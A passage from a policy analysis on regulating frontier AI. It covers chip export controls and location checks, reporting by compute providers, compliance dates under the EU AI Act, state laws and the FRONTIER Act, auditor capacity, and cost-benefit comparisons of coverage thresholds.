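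In December 2026 Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about how well such duties work. The House interviewed him behind closed doors for 11 hours on December 1, and he appeared before the Senate Banking Committee two days later. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

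Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that had bought Nvidia chips. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports Nvidia's defence that the government never put Megaspeed on its list of restricted companies or sent an "is informed" letter about it. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, a month after Commerce investigators asked for its sales records. The House committee's Republican majority said that Huang didn't know or couldn't recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed or how it had vetted the company.

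Whether or not Nvidia broke the law, the case shows a weakness in duties that depend on what a company knows. A chipmaker loses sales if it investigates a customer and finds a problem, but if it doesn't investigate, it can say it didn't know. The training reports in the January 2024 proposal had the same weakness. To get useful information from chipmakers, an agency would have to require specific checks, records of those checks, and reports when a customer fails them.

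The hearings are less relevant to which American models are dangerous. In the *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the chairman, Senator Tim Scott, lists the committee's concerns as smuggling, intermediaries in other countries, and remote access from China to chips. A chipmaker could prevent all three and still know nothing about a model that an American lab trained on chips it bought legally.

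### Location checks on chips

The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to carry, or come with, a way of verifying that nobody has diverted them to a forbidden destination. The best-known method uses the speed of light. A server sends a random number to the chip, which signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

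maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2

If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, couldn't reply in less than 38 milliseconds. A slow network can only make a chip seem further away than it is, so the method is hard to cheat unless somebody extracts the secret key. The owner can also disconnect the chip, and then the government learns only that it has stopped replying.

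Dorsey, then at the conservative Heritage Foundation, wrote in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (2026) that the method's developers had demonstrated it on H100s. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, told Congress in March 2026 that the bill's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia staff had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Foster had nothing from the company in writing.

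Nvidia's recent conduct suggests that at least a basic version is practical. On November 30, the day before the House interview, the company said it would require foreign cloud companies that rent out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence, software that lets them prove where each chip is. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips and that BIS uses the records in its audits. That is about one in 200 of all AI chips in the world, counting other companies' chips. Nvidia can drop the requirement at any time, so the agency should treat it like developers' voluntary commitments and test a baseline without it.

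The Chip Security Act has strong support but has weakened over time. Legis1 reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0, and that the version introduced in May 2025 gave Commerce 180 days to put its main requirements in place. By August, a text from the House Rules Committee (2025) allowed a year but still required location verification before export. The text that the Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 also allowed a year. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that this text let Commerce choose among several mechanisms, including periodic visits to the buyer's premises. Rehman objects that a buyer who knows the date of a visit can move the evidence beforehand.

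In July, Capitol Hill sources expected the bill to be added to the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. Congress was still negotiating in mid-November, with a final text due in December, so an agency could not yet include location checks in its baseline as a legal requirement.

Even if the bill passes, it will do little for a domestic frontier AI rule, because the March text covers only chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad. A location check also can't detect remote access, such as a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia, because the chips are still where they are supposed to be.

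### Which hardware mechanisms are ready

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have working systems or functional prototypes, "near-term" ones need engineering but no fundamental research, and "requires R&D" ones have no working prototype. The lowest rating is "speculative." The paper rates five ways of monitoring computing as follows.

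| Mechanism | Who would supply the information | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Billing and usage records | Compute provider | Currently deployable |
| Software that recognises AI training | Compute provider | Currently deployable with cooperative customers, near-term with evasive ones |
| Identity checks on customers | Compute provider | Near-term |
| Electricity monitoring | Data-centre operator | Currently deployable for rough detection, near-term for identifying AI |
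| Counting operations on the chip | Chipmaker | Requires R&D |

Checking a single customer's identity is technically simple, but identity checks rate below billing records because a customer refused by one provider could go to another unless the providers coordinated.

A chip that securely counted its own operations would solve several of the problems above, because it would record training in the developer's own data centre and across several providers. Security features would need little space on the chip. One design uses 10,000 security blocks of under 40,000 transistors each, or at most 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. H100s already have counters that track operations, but these are meant for finding faults, and an owner could tamper with them through the chip's firmware.

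The review cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure metering, and another four years to get it into enough chips. If they started now, they would finish between 2032 and 2034. An agency writing a rule today can study metering as a future option, but it can't count benefits from it in the rule's first five years. Billing records are the only item in the table that an agency could rely on from the first day for nearly every large customer.

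### Developer duties with an outside check

Reports from cloud providers could make it harder for developers to evade their duties. Suppose a developer saves $3 million a year by hiding a model from the agency. If it has a 10% chance of getting caught, the fine has to exceed $30 million to make hiding unprofitable. If the reports raise that chance to 80%, the fine only has to exceed $3.75 million.

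The reports could also be cheap. If 25 core providers each spent 300 hours a year on them, at the $118 an hour that Commerce used for a manager's time, the reports would cost $885,000. If seven developers each spent $3 million on their duties, they would spend $21 million in total. If those duties produced $21 million in benefits, the provider reports would cover their own cost by making the duties a little over 4% more effective.

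Reports from cloud providers may add little to what the agency knows about prominent developers. It already knows that Anthropic trains large models, and a famous company with hundreds of employees who might talk would find it difficult to hide one. The reports are more useful for identifying new developers, foreign developers that rent American machines, and companies that report suspiciously low figures. They would therefore be more useful if the agency chose a threshold of 10^25 operations, or if the number of developers grew to the 30 or so that the forecasts suggest for 2028.

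| Arrangement | What it adds | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Developers only | Tests, safeguards and decisions about release | Developers that hide a run or report too little |
| Developers and compute providers | An independent record of large rented runs, and a way to cut off a customer | Runs in developers' own data centres, and runs split into small pieces |
| Developers, providers and chipmakers | A list of companies with enough chips to train at the cutoff | What those companies do with the chips |

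Moving the safety duties entirely to providers or chipmakers would appear to cost little in the agency's accounts, but mostly because those companies couldn't perform them. It would be more useful to compare the first two rows of the table, treating the cluster threshold and the providers' reporting threshold as separate provisions. The agency could then add a duty on cluster owners to report capacity, which would cover Google and Meta, and see whether the extra coverage was worth the cost.

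A cloud provider's ability to shut down a customer deserves its own estimate of costs and benefits. This ability costs very little for a provider that can already suspend accounts for nonpayment. If the Commerce Department ordered a developer to stop running a dangerous model, as the July FRONTIER Act would allow, the provider could enforce the order even if the developer had lost control of the model. A shutdown would not help if thieves had already copied the model's parameters elsewhere.

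### Privacy, foreign customers and trade

The effect on privacy depends on which customers the rule covers. The January 2024 proposal would have required providers to collect identity documents or similar evidence from foreign customers, however little they spent, because it was meant to catch hackers as well as AI developers. A rule that required reports only above 7 million H100 hours would affect companies spending about $14 million or more a year, whose identities providers already know. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal under which providers would track accumulated chip-hours without looking at a customer's data or code. Software that analyses the workload is more intrusive, because customers may fear that the provider, which is sometimes a competitor, will learn how they train their models.

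The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, says that location checks on chips protect privacy and don't enable government surveillance. *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, argues that they would weaken the security of American chips and of the allies who depend on them. The privacy claim is plausible for a simple timing check, which reveals only roughly where a chip is. The security objection is stronger against remote off-switches than against checks that only require the chip to send a signed reply. But any new feature that answers outside requests gives attackers another target, and a flaw in it would be present in every chip of that model.

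Foreign customers can also go elsewhere. Suppose an American provider earns $1 billion a year from foreign AI customers at a 30% profit margin. Losing 1% of that business would cost it $3 million in profit, more than 30 times the highest yearly compliance cost that Commerce estimated for a provider in 2024. Because a small drop in foreign demand can cost a provider more than compliance does, the agency should ask providers about that demand before proposing identity checks on every account. Under the 2003 Circular, agencies should focus on effects on people in the United States and report effects abroad separately, so the agency should include the provider's lost profit in the main total but not the foreign customer's inconvenience.

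The November export rule shows how quickly trade costs spread beyond China. Morrison Foerster reports that the rule added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion. Qualifying buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt. A Malaysian cloud company may now need a licence for chips that an American competitor in the same city can get without one. That protects American companies in the short run but gives foreign governments a reason to look for other suppliers.

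The Center for AI Safety argues that location checks would ease this problem, because officials who could verify where chips went would be able to approve more exports. An agency could count this benefit only if the rule tied easier licences to verified chips. Otherwise exporters might pay for the checks and still face the same restrictions.

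## The record of phase-in periods and compliance dates

Besides setting the cutoff, the exemptions and the regulated party, an agency has to choose when each duty begins. The 2003 Circular A-4 says that delay can permanently lose benefits. OMB's example is a fishery whose spawning stock may fall so low during a delay that the fishery is at risk. But lead time can make compliance much cheaper, especially in an industry that plans production a year or more ahead.

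The American Action Forum's *Comments on the Proposed OMB Circular No. A-4* (2023) makes the cost argument in more detail. A longer "runway" lets companies spread staff training and new practices over more time. The think tank suggests that an extra six or twelve months could sometimes lower costs with little loss of benefits, but it offers this as a hypothetical, without data.

### When a delay pays

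Postponing a duty is worthwhile only if it saves more than the expected harm that the duty would have prevented in the meantime:

set-up cost saved + running cost saved > fall in yearly probability × size of the loss × years of delay

Suppose a rule lowers the yearly probability of a $10 billion catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points. The rule then prevents $50 million of expected harm a year. If delaying it by a year cuts set-up costs by $20 million and spares companies $25 million of running costs, the delay saves $45 million but forgoes the $50 million benefit, leaving society $5 million worse off. The table changes one or two of these invented inputs at a time.

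| Case | Costs saved | Expected harm no longer prevented | Net effect of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year, original figures | $45m | $50m | −$5m |
| One year, probability falls by only 0.4 points | $45m | $40m | +$5m |
| One year, loss of $20bn | $45m | $100m | −$55m |
| One year, yearly benefit doubles during the year | $45m | $72m | −$27m |
| Six months, original figures | $32.5m | $25m | +$7.5m |
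| Six months, yearly benefit growing at the same rate | $32.5m | $30m | +$2.5m |

The one-year delay breaks even when the rule lowers the probability by 0.45 points. Nobody can estimate a rule's effect on catastrophic risk that precisely, so an agency shouldn't put much weight on whether the top row is slightly negative or positive.

The six-month rows are more useful. They assume that companies get the whole $20 million set-up saving from the first six months of extra time. Each month after that saves about $2 million in running costs and gives up about $4 million of protection. On the original figures, a delay of more than 9.6 months gives up more in protection than it saves. An agency should ask companies how much each extra month would save them, because a single estimate for a one-year delay might not show that a shorter delay is better.

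The set-up saving is easy to overstate because companies only postpone most set-up costs. Delaying $100 million of set-up spending by a year saves $6.5 million in present value at a 7% discount rate and $2.9 million at 3%. A saving of $20 million has to come mainly from doing the work more cheaply, for example by avoiding rush fees for scarce auditors or not having to rewrite a safety framework when the final rules come out.

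The formula also leaves out harm that continues after the delay ends. If a developer releases a dangerous model's parameters during the delay, nobody can recall them when the duty begins, so the harm can continue, as with the overfished stock in OMB's example. Delaying a duty to test models before release therefore does more harm than delaying a duty to publish a report, which a developer can still write later.

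### The European Union's deadlines

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, and its duties begin in stages. The dates in the table come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, and from the law firm Cooley.

| Duties | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Unchanged |
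| High-risk systems in areas such as hiring and education | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into products such as toys and medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Machine-readable labels on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | August 2026 | December 2026 |

The general-purpose duties are the closest European equivalent of a frontier AI rule, and they began on time even though the guidance was late. The Act set a deadline of May 2, 2025 for the code of practice, which explains how developers can comply, but the Commission published it on July 10, 23 days before the duties began. The Act also barred the Commission from fining developers for the first year and gave them until August 2027 to bring models already on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

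An American agency could also analyse the option of having a duty take effect before its penalties do. Developers that comply during the year without fines would provide some of the benefits early, and those that aren't ready wouldn't be fined because guidance was late. The agency would need to estimate how many developers would comply without the threat of a fine. The share might be high if the rule covers only a few well-known companies under public scrutiny.

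The high-risk duties fared worse, mainly because the technical standards weren't ready. In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards bodies to deliver them by April 2025. The European Parliament reports that the bodies missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. They published one standard in October 2026 and are still developing the rest.

The Commission proposed a postponement on November 19, 2025 (Euronews, 2025). The postponement took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. In the eight months between, companies had to decide whether to prepare for a deadline that would probably move.

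A postponement that comes so late saves little set-up cost, because any company that took the deadline seriously has already spent the money. It benefits companies that did nothing the most, and gives them less reason to prepare for the next deadline. An agency that wants to give companies more time should therefore do so when it issues the rule, and should lower its estimate of the rule's benefits if later postponements are likely.

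The original August 2026 date was practically impossible to meet, according to the lawyer Joerg Heidrich, whose view is reported by the technology news site The Decoder. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the EU only gave itself more time and left the Act's excessive demands in place. Both could easily be right, since postponing an impossible deadline doesn't make the duties any easier to understand.

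The final law has fixed dates, but the Commission had first proposed a date that depended on readiness. According to the website Agent Liability EU, the duties would have begun once standards and guidance were in place, or in December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest. Comments collected by the Council of the EU (2026) show that Ireland preferred fixed extensions because they gave companies legal certainty.

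A conditional date protects companies from having to comply before standards exist. But it lets whoever writes the standards decide when the law takes effect, and employees of the regulated companies often sit on standards committees. A final date limits how much they can gain by working slowly.

### American dates

California's governor signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and developers had to comply about three months later, from January 1, 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but its duties begin on January 1, 2027. California could allow less time because most of the leading developers had already written safety policies voluntarily. By January 2027 they will also have had a year of practice complying with SB 53, so further delay in New York would save them little.

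The July text of the FRONTIER Act sets several time limits, some of which start at enactment and others when a company grows or the government acts.

| Duty or decision | Date |
|---|---|
| Reports on new models, and reports of critical incidents | No separate date, so from enactment |
| Commerce Department's rules on safety frameworks and on licensing assessors | Within 180 days of enactment |
| Framework, audit and registration for large developers | One year after enactment, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later |
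| Assessment of very large developers | One year after Commerce licenses the first organisation with capacity, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later |
| Higher thresholds | At least 180 days after Commerce publishes the final regulation |

The department would struggle to finish its rules in 180 days. OIRA can take up to 90 days to review a draft, and it normally reviews a significant rule twice, once before the agency proposes it and again before the agency makes it final. Two 90-day reviews would leave no time to write the rule or read public comments.

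If the rules are late, the deadline for companies doesn't move. If Commerce took nine months to issue them, developers would have three months to produce a framework that complies, much as European developers had 23 days with the code of practice. It would be better to give developers six months from the final rule, with a latest possible deadline such as 18 months after enactment.

The bill's effect on state law is a more serious problem. Section 9, which stops states from imposing new duties on the same subjects, has no delayed effective date, but the federal framework duty begins a year after enactment. If section 9 overrides SB 53, as the sponsors' summary indicates, California's framework duty would end a year before the federal one starts. The word "new" might save existing laws, but a developer could argue otherwise.

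That gap would compare poorly in the delay calculation because companies that already have frameworks would save almost no set-up cost, while the public would lose protection it has now. The U.S. House of Representatives could avoid the gap by keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal duty begins. The revised bill of late 2026 would also remove the gap, since it leaves stronger state laws in place.

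The White House accord of September 2026 had no dates at first. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes the accord as a plan built on independent audits and internal controls. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that on December 3 the administration and the six companies agreed on the following dates.

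| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The companies have four weeks to hire an auditor, but the auditor has no deadline to finish. The board meeting is an even weaker commitment, because the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* says only that the companies "will aim to" hold it. An agency could count these promises in one of its baselines, but it shouldn't assume that any audit will be complete when its own rule takes effect.

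The FRONTIER Act has a similar weakness. A large developer must retain an auditor by the one-year deadline and publish the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, but the bill sets no deadline for the auditor to deliver the report. The developer's framework is due on the same day as the hiring, so the auditor may start by checking compliance with a brand-new document. The first useful audit would probably come well into the second year. An agency would overstate the benefits of audits if it counted a full year of them from the date of hiring.

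### Delay measured in model generations

A one-year delay is short for a power plant that will run for 40 years, but the leading AI companies replace their models much faster. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, GPT-5.3 Codex in February 2026 and GPT-5.5 in April. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Opus 4.6 in February and Claude Mythos Preview in April. Each company released a new leading model every two to two and a half months.

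Some releases improve on the last one much more than others, so it also helps to measure a delay by the progress made during it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main result, that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

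The table's last column multiplies each delay by those figures to show how long the same progress would have taken at the earlier pace.

| Delay | Example | New leading models per company | Months of progress at the earlier pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | FRONTIER Act's time for newly large developers | 1–2 | 6 (5–8) |
| 6 months | FRONTIER Act's time for Commerce to write rules | 2–3 | 11 (9–17) |
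| 12 months | FRONTIER Act's framework deadline | 5–6 | 23 (18–34) |
| 16 months | EU postponement of the main high-risk duties | 6–8 | 30 (24–45) |
| 18 months | Lead time in the SAFE AI Act draft | 7–9 | 34 (27–50) |

The last column depends heavily on one company and on tasks with clear answers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. At 1.4, a year's delay would cover about 17 months of progress at the earlier pace. Lorica also reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, so the table may understate how much progress a delay beginning in 2027 would cover.

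METR also measures the length of the tasks that models can complete, based on how long the tasks take people. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, calculates that this length has been growing about tenfold a year, though its author expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. At that rate, if the duty began six months later, models would by then be able to complete tasks about three times as long. Such figures may become harder for an agency to get, because Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' abilities are becoming harder to measure.

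An agency that assumes the same yearly harm throughout a delay needs to justify that assumption, although the evidence above doesn't show that risk doubles whenever progress does. Better models might also help defenders, and benchmark scores don't measure the probability of catastrophe.

Fast progress can also make a rule out of date before companies have to comply with it. If Commerce writes its framework requirements six months after enactment and companies must comply six months later, the leading developers will each have released two or three more models by then. The FRONTIER Act requires Commerce to review the requirements at least once a year, but this helps only if the review is quick.

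### Which duties, companies and models should go first

A rule can delay some requirements without delaying others. Incident reports need little preparation, so postponing them saves almost nothing and leaves the government without information about what is going wrong. Audits need trained people and agreed methods, so lead time can make them cheaper and better. The FRONTIER Act broadly follows this order, with incident reports first and audits later.

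Reports also help the agency set the later dates. If early reports show that a company has lost control of a model, the agency has evidence for holding the audits sooner. If the agency instead delays every requirement by a year, it will learn little during that year. The agency should therefore treat the information from early reports as a benefit, even if it can't put a dollar value on it.

Starting with large companies makes sense when the rule covers many small ones. At a cutoff of 10^26 operations, the rule may cover only about seven developers, nearly all of which can afford to comply at once. At 10^25, the agency might start with the few that spend more than $1 billion and give the rest another year. This would also reduce competition for auditors, who could finish with the largest developers before starting on the others.

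American securities law shows how a temporary delay for small companies can become permanent. Large public companies began the Sarbanes-Oxley audits of their financial controls in late 2004. The Securities and Exchange Commission repeatedly postponed the date for small companies, and in 2010 Congress exempted them from the audits. The exemption may well have been right, since such audits seem to have reduced small companies' market value. But an agency that counts benefits from small AI developers' compliance starting in the third year should allow for the chance that they never have to comply.

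The EU gives older general-purpose models extra time for a different reason. Their developers may not have kept the records that a new rule requires, and recreating them could cost more than keeping them would have. The extension probably reduces protection only slightly for models that a company runs on its own servers, because at the recent pace a leading company will have replaced its August 2025 models about ten times by August 2027, and few customers will still use the old ones.

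A company might rush out a model just before the deadline or keep changing an old one so that it stays exempt. The EU had to settle a related question for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the amendment clarified that such a system counts as already on the market if at least one unit was there before the deadline. For AI models, the agency would have to decide how much further training turns an old model into a new one.

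The FRONTIER Act has no general exemption for older models, and a large developer's framework must cover all of the developer's frontier models. However, reports are due only on new or substantially modified models, so a model released the day before enactment may never need one. Requiring a short report on each older model still in use after a year would close that gap at low cost.

### Whether auditors and standards would be ready

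The European record suggests that regulators should check, before setting a compliance date, whether the people and documents the rule depends on will exist by then. Some of those needed for general-purpose models still don't exist. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested technical standards for these models, according to the European Parliament. The Commission refers developers to the code of practice, but following the code, unlike following a formal standard, doesn't give a company a legal presumption that it has complied.

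The missing standards matter less for the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit than for its licensed assessments. Auditors need access and expertise, but no outside benchmark, to check whether a company followed its own framework, while assessors judging whether the framework is good enough need a view of how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it. An agency could therefore start audits before the methods for assessing adequacy are ready.

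Only a few organisations have done anything like the harder job. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study in which METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's later assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, or about 27.5 staff-weeks. Repeating that twice a year at all six accord companies would take about 330 staff-weeks a year, or roughly seven full-time staff.

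METR's small team of seven studied only how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. A licensed assessor would also have to examine security, misuse and company governance. It would need specialists whom AI companies are also trying to hire, and the bill requires it to be independent of the industry. Pay and conflicts of interest could easily limit the supply of assessors more than the number of hours does.

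Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors under the White House accord. The question is fair, though Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance services and would gain from a requirement to use accredited firms. The FRONTIER Act addresses it only for the top tier of developers, whose auditors must be licensed. Auditors of other large developers need only show competence and have no financial interest in the company.

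Even a capable reviewer may report too late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, covered models that existed on July 15, sixteen weeks earlier. A leading company could release one or two more models in that time. METR agreed that the models it reviewed posed a low catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The FRONTIER Act's regular six-month reports could come even later, though the bill also requires an assessor to report within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds.

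The bill ties the start of these assessments to the first licensed organisation "with capacity to accept an engagement". This avoids requiring companies to hire an assessor before one exists, but a single small organisation could trigger the duty for every very large developer. If Commerce licensed nobody, the duty would never begin. A more reliable trigger would require enough licensed capacity for all the covered companies. It would also set a latest start date that applies even if capacity falls short, with government evaluators making up the shortfall.

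Congress would also learn about shortages too late to adjust the first deadlines. The Government Accountability Office would have to report on the market for licensed assessors within a year of enactment. By then the ordinary audit duty would already be starting, and the report wouldn't cover the auditors who do those audits. A survey of assessors and auditors six months after enactment would cost little and would let Congress decide on any extension before companies had paid to meet the original date.

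## A worked comparison of less and more stringent options

An agency that has chosen its dates and regulated party still has to compare looser and stricter choices of which developers to cover. The comparison is clearest when every option imposes the same duties:

- Option A covers developers above 10^26 operations that also pass the July FRONTIER Act's top-tier test, with revenue over $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion in three years.
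- Option B covers developers above 10^26 operations that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years, whatever their revenue.
- Option C covers every developer above 10^25 operations.

Option B covers every firm that option A covers, and option C covers every firm that option B covers. Each covered firm must publish a safety framework, test its models, report incidents and pay for a yearly audit. The July FRONTIER Act would not allow option C, but an agency may analyse it anyway.

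| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Firms under A | 5 | Assumed |
| Firms under B | 12 | Assumed; the model forecasts imply about 9 developers above 10^26 at the end of 2026 and 17 a year later |
| Firms under C | 30 | Rounded from the 28 that the forecasts imply for the end of 2026 |
| Yearly cost per firm | $5 million | Invented: the $3 million audit used earlier, plus $2 million for everything else |
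| Loss in a catastrophe | $10 billion | Invented; ten times the property damage in the FRONTIER Act's definition |
| Existing duties | None | A simplification, dropped below |

### The round-number version

Dividing each step's cost by the $10 billion loss gives the reduction in the yearly probability of catastrophe at which it breaks even.

| Option | Firms | Total cost | Incremental cost | Reduction needed for the step to break even |
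|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | $25m | $25m | 0.25 percentage points |
| B | 12 | $60m | $35m | 0.35 points |
| C | 30 | $150m | $90m | 0.9 points |

Moving from Option A to Option B is worthwhile if covering seven more firms prevents one $10 billion catastrophe every 286 years. Moving from B to C, which covers another 18 firms, is worthwhile if it prevents one every 111 years.

### When risk differs from firm to firm

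The break-even figures don't depend on how dangerous each firm is. To estimate the benefit of a step, the agency has to add up the harm prevented at each firm the step brings in:

incremental benefit = sum over newly covered firms of (yearly probability of catastrophe × share the duty prevents × loss)

If a loss would be $10 billion and covering a firm costs $5 million, the benefits of coverage exceed its cost when the probability of the loss times the share the rule would prevent is more than 0.05%, or one in 2,000. The table works through two hypothetical cases. In both, the 30 firms' yearly probabilities add up to a little over 10%.

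| Case | Newly covered firms | Yearly probability per firm | Share prevented | Benefit per firm | Net benefit of the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless followers | 5 largest | 0.4% | 20% | $8m | +$15m |
| | 7 added by B | 0.4% | 20% | $8m | +$21m |
| | 18 added by C | 0.3% | 30% | $9m | +$72m |
| Risk at the frontier | 5 largest | 1.5% | 20% | $30m | +$125m |
| | 7 added by B | 0.3% | 20% | $6m | +$7m |
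| | 18 added by C | 0.05% | 30% | $1.5m | −$63m |

Option C is best in the first case, with total net benefits of $108 million compared with $36 million for B. The followers' models are nearly as capable as the leaders' and have weaker safeguards, so the duty can prevent more harm. In the second case B is best, with total net benefits of $132 million. C is still $69 million better than no rule, but choosing it over B would forgo $63 million a year in net benefits.

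Compared with B, C would gain $72 million in the first case and lose $63 million in the second. If these were the only two possibilities, the agency should choose C if it thought the first was more than about 47% likely, because C's expected gain would then exceed its expected loss.

The short lag between open and closed models on hacking tasks fits the first case fairly well. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, adds a reason to expect more followers, which is that once somebody has demonstrated a capability, better hardware and algorithms make it cheaper to reproduce, so more people find it worth acquiring. In support of the second case, the leading closed models pulled well ahead in April 2026, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* argued against a cutoff far below the frontier because smaller general-purpose models had not yet posed extreme risks.

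Adding up benefits firm by firm can also overstate the benefits of option C. Suppose six followers release equally capable open models, and a terrorist can use any of them. Making five of the six add safeguards prevents almost nothing, because the terrorist will download the sixth. If the sixth developer is abroad and ignores American law, even option C may not get it to add safeguards. Adding up benefits is more accurate for accidents inside a company, where one firm's precautions still help when another firm takes none.

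### Sensitivity to the assumptions

The next table changes one assumption at a time and gives the break-even reduction for each step, in percentage points a year.

| Change | From A to B | From B to C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0.9 |
| Loss of $1 billion | 3.5 | 9 |
| Loss of $100 billion | 0.035 | 0.09 |
| Loss of $1 trillion | 0.0035 | 0.009 |
| Cost of $3 million per firm | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| Cost of $460,000 per firm, the highest EU figure | 0.03 | 0.08 |
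| Cost of 17% of one training run at the cutoff | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| 5, 8 and 28 firms | 0.15 | 1.0 |
| State and EU duties already in force | 0.21 | 0.72 |

The size of the loss matters most because its plausible range is so wide. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, cites earlier RAND work that used cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters to construct plausible AI incidents costing from millions of dollars to billions or more. Jackson expects smaller incidents to be frequent and thinks their total cost could be very large. For a $1 billion loss, it is therefore better to count incidents than to ask about a single catastrophe. The step to C would have to prevent one such incident every 11 years.

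In the frontier case, C becomes the best option once the loss from a catastrophe exceeds $33 billion, with no change in anyone's probability of causing one.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that the EU AI Act could add as much as 17% to the development costs of affected AI projects. Applying that percentage to the rental cost of one run gives a cost per firm of $24 million at 10^26 operations and $2.4 million at 10^25. At those costs, the followers become much cheaper to cover than the middle group, so the step to C needs the smaller reduction. The 17% figure is weak evidence because it is an upper estimate and wasn't made for audits of frontier developers.

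The $5 million also leaves out the value lost when firms abandon models. If the duties led one follower a year to abandon a model worth $90 million to society, moving to option C would cost twice as much.

A count of about eight developers above 10^26 fits the evidence for 2026 better than 12. Using eight would lower the added cost of moving to option B and slightly raise the added cost of moving to option C. Growth in the number of developers matters more, because the forecasts imply about 60 above 10^25 by the end of 2028. Option C's total cost would then double to $300 million a year if nobody raised the threshold.

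*Silent Revision* (2026) counts 12 developers that have published safety frameworks since the Seoul AI summit of 2024. The EU's code of practice and California's law both require such frameworks. The last row of the table shows the cost of the steps if all 12 firms under B, and half of the 18 followers, already do the $2 million of non-audit work for other governments. The steps then cost $21 million and $72 million.

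The lower cost figures don't make the rule more worthwhile, because the baseline now also includes the safety benefits of those frameworks. For most of the firms, the rule's benefit has to come from the audit alone.

The agency shouldn't assume that existing duties work perfectly either. *Silent Revision* compares every public version of the twelve developers' frameworks with the developers' own accounts of their changes, and finds that the accounts often make it hard to tell what changed. An audit that caught a developer quietly weakening its framework would provide a benefit that publication alone doesn't.

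The choice between a 3% and a 7% discount rate doesn't affect the break-even figures if each year's spending reduces risk in the same year, but it does if firms spend money years before the risk falls. Suppose option C runs for ten years but the followers' models become dangerous only in the last five. To break even, moving from B to C would then have to lower the yearly risk in those five years by 1.94 points at 3%, or 2.16 points at 7%.

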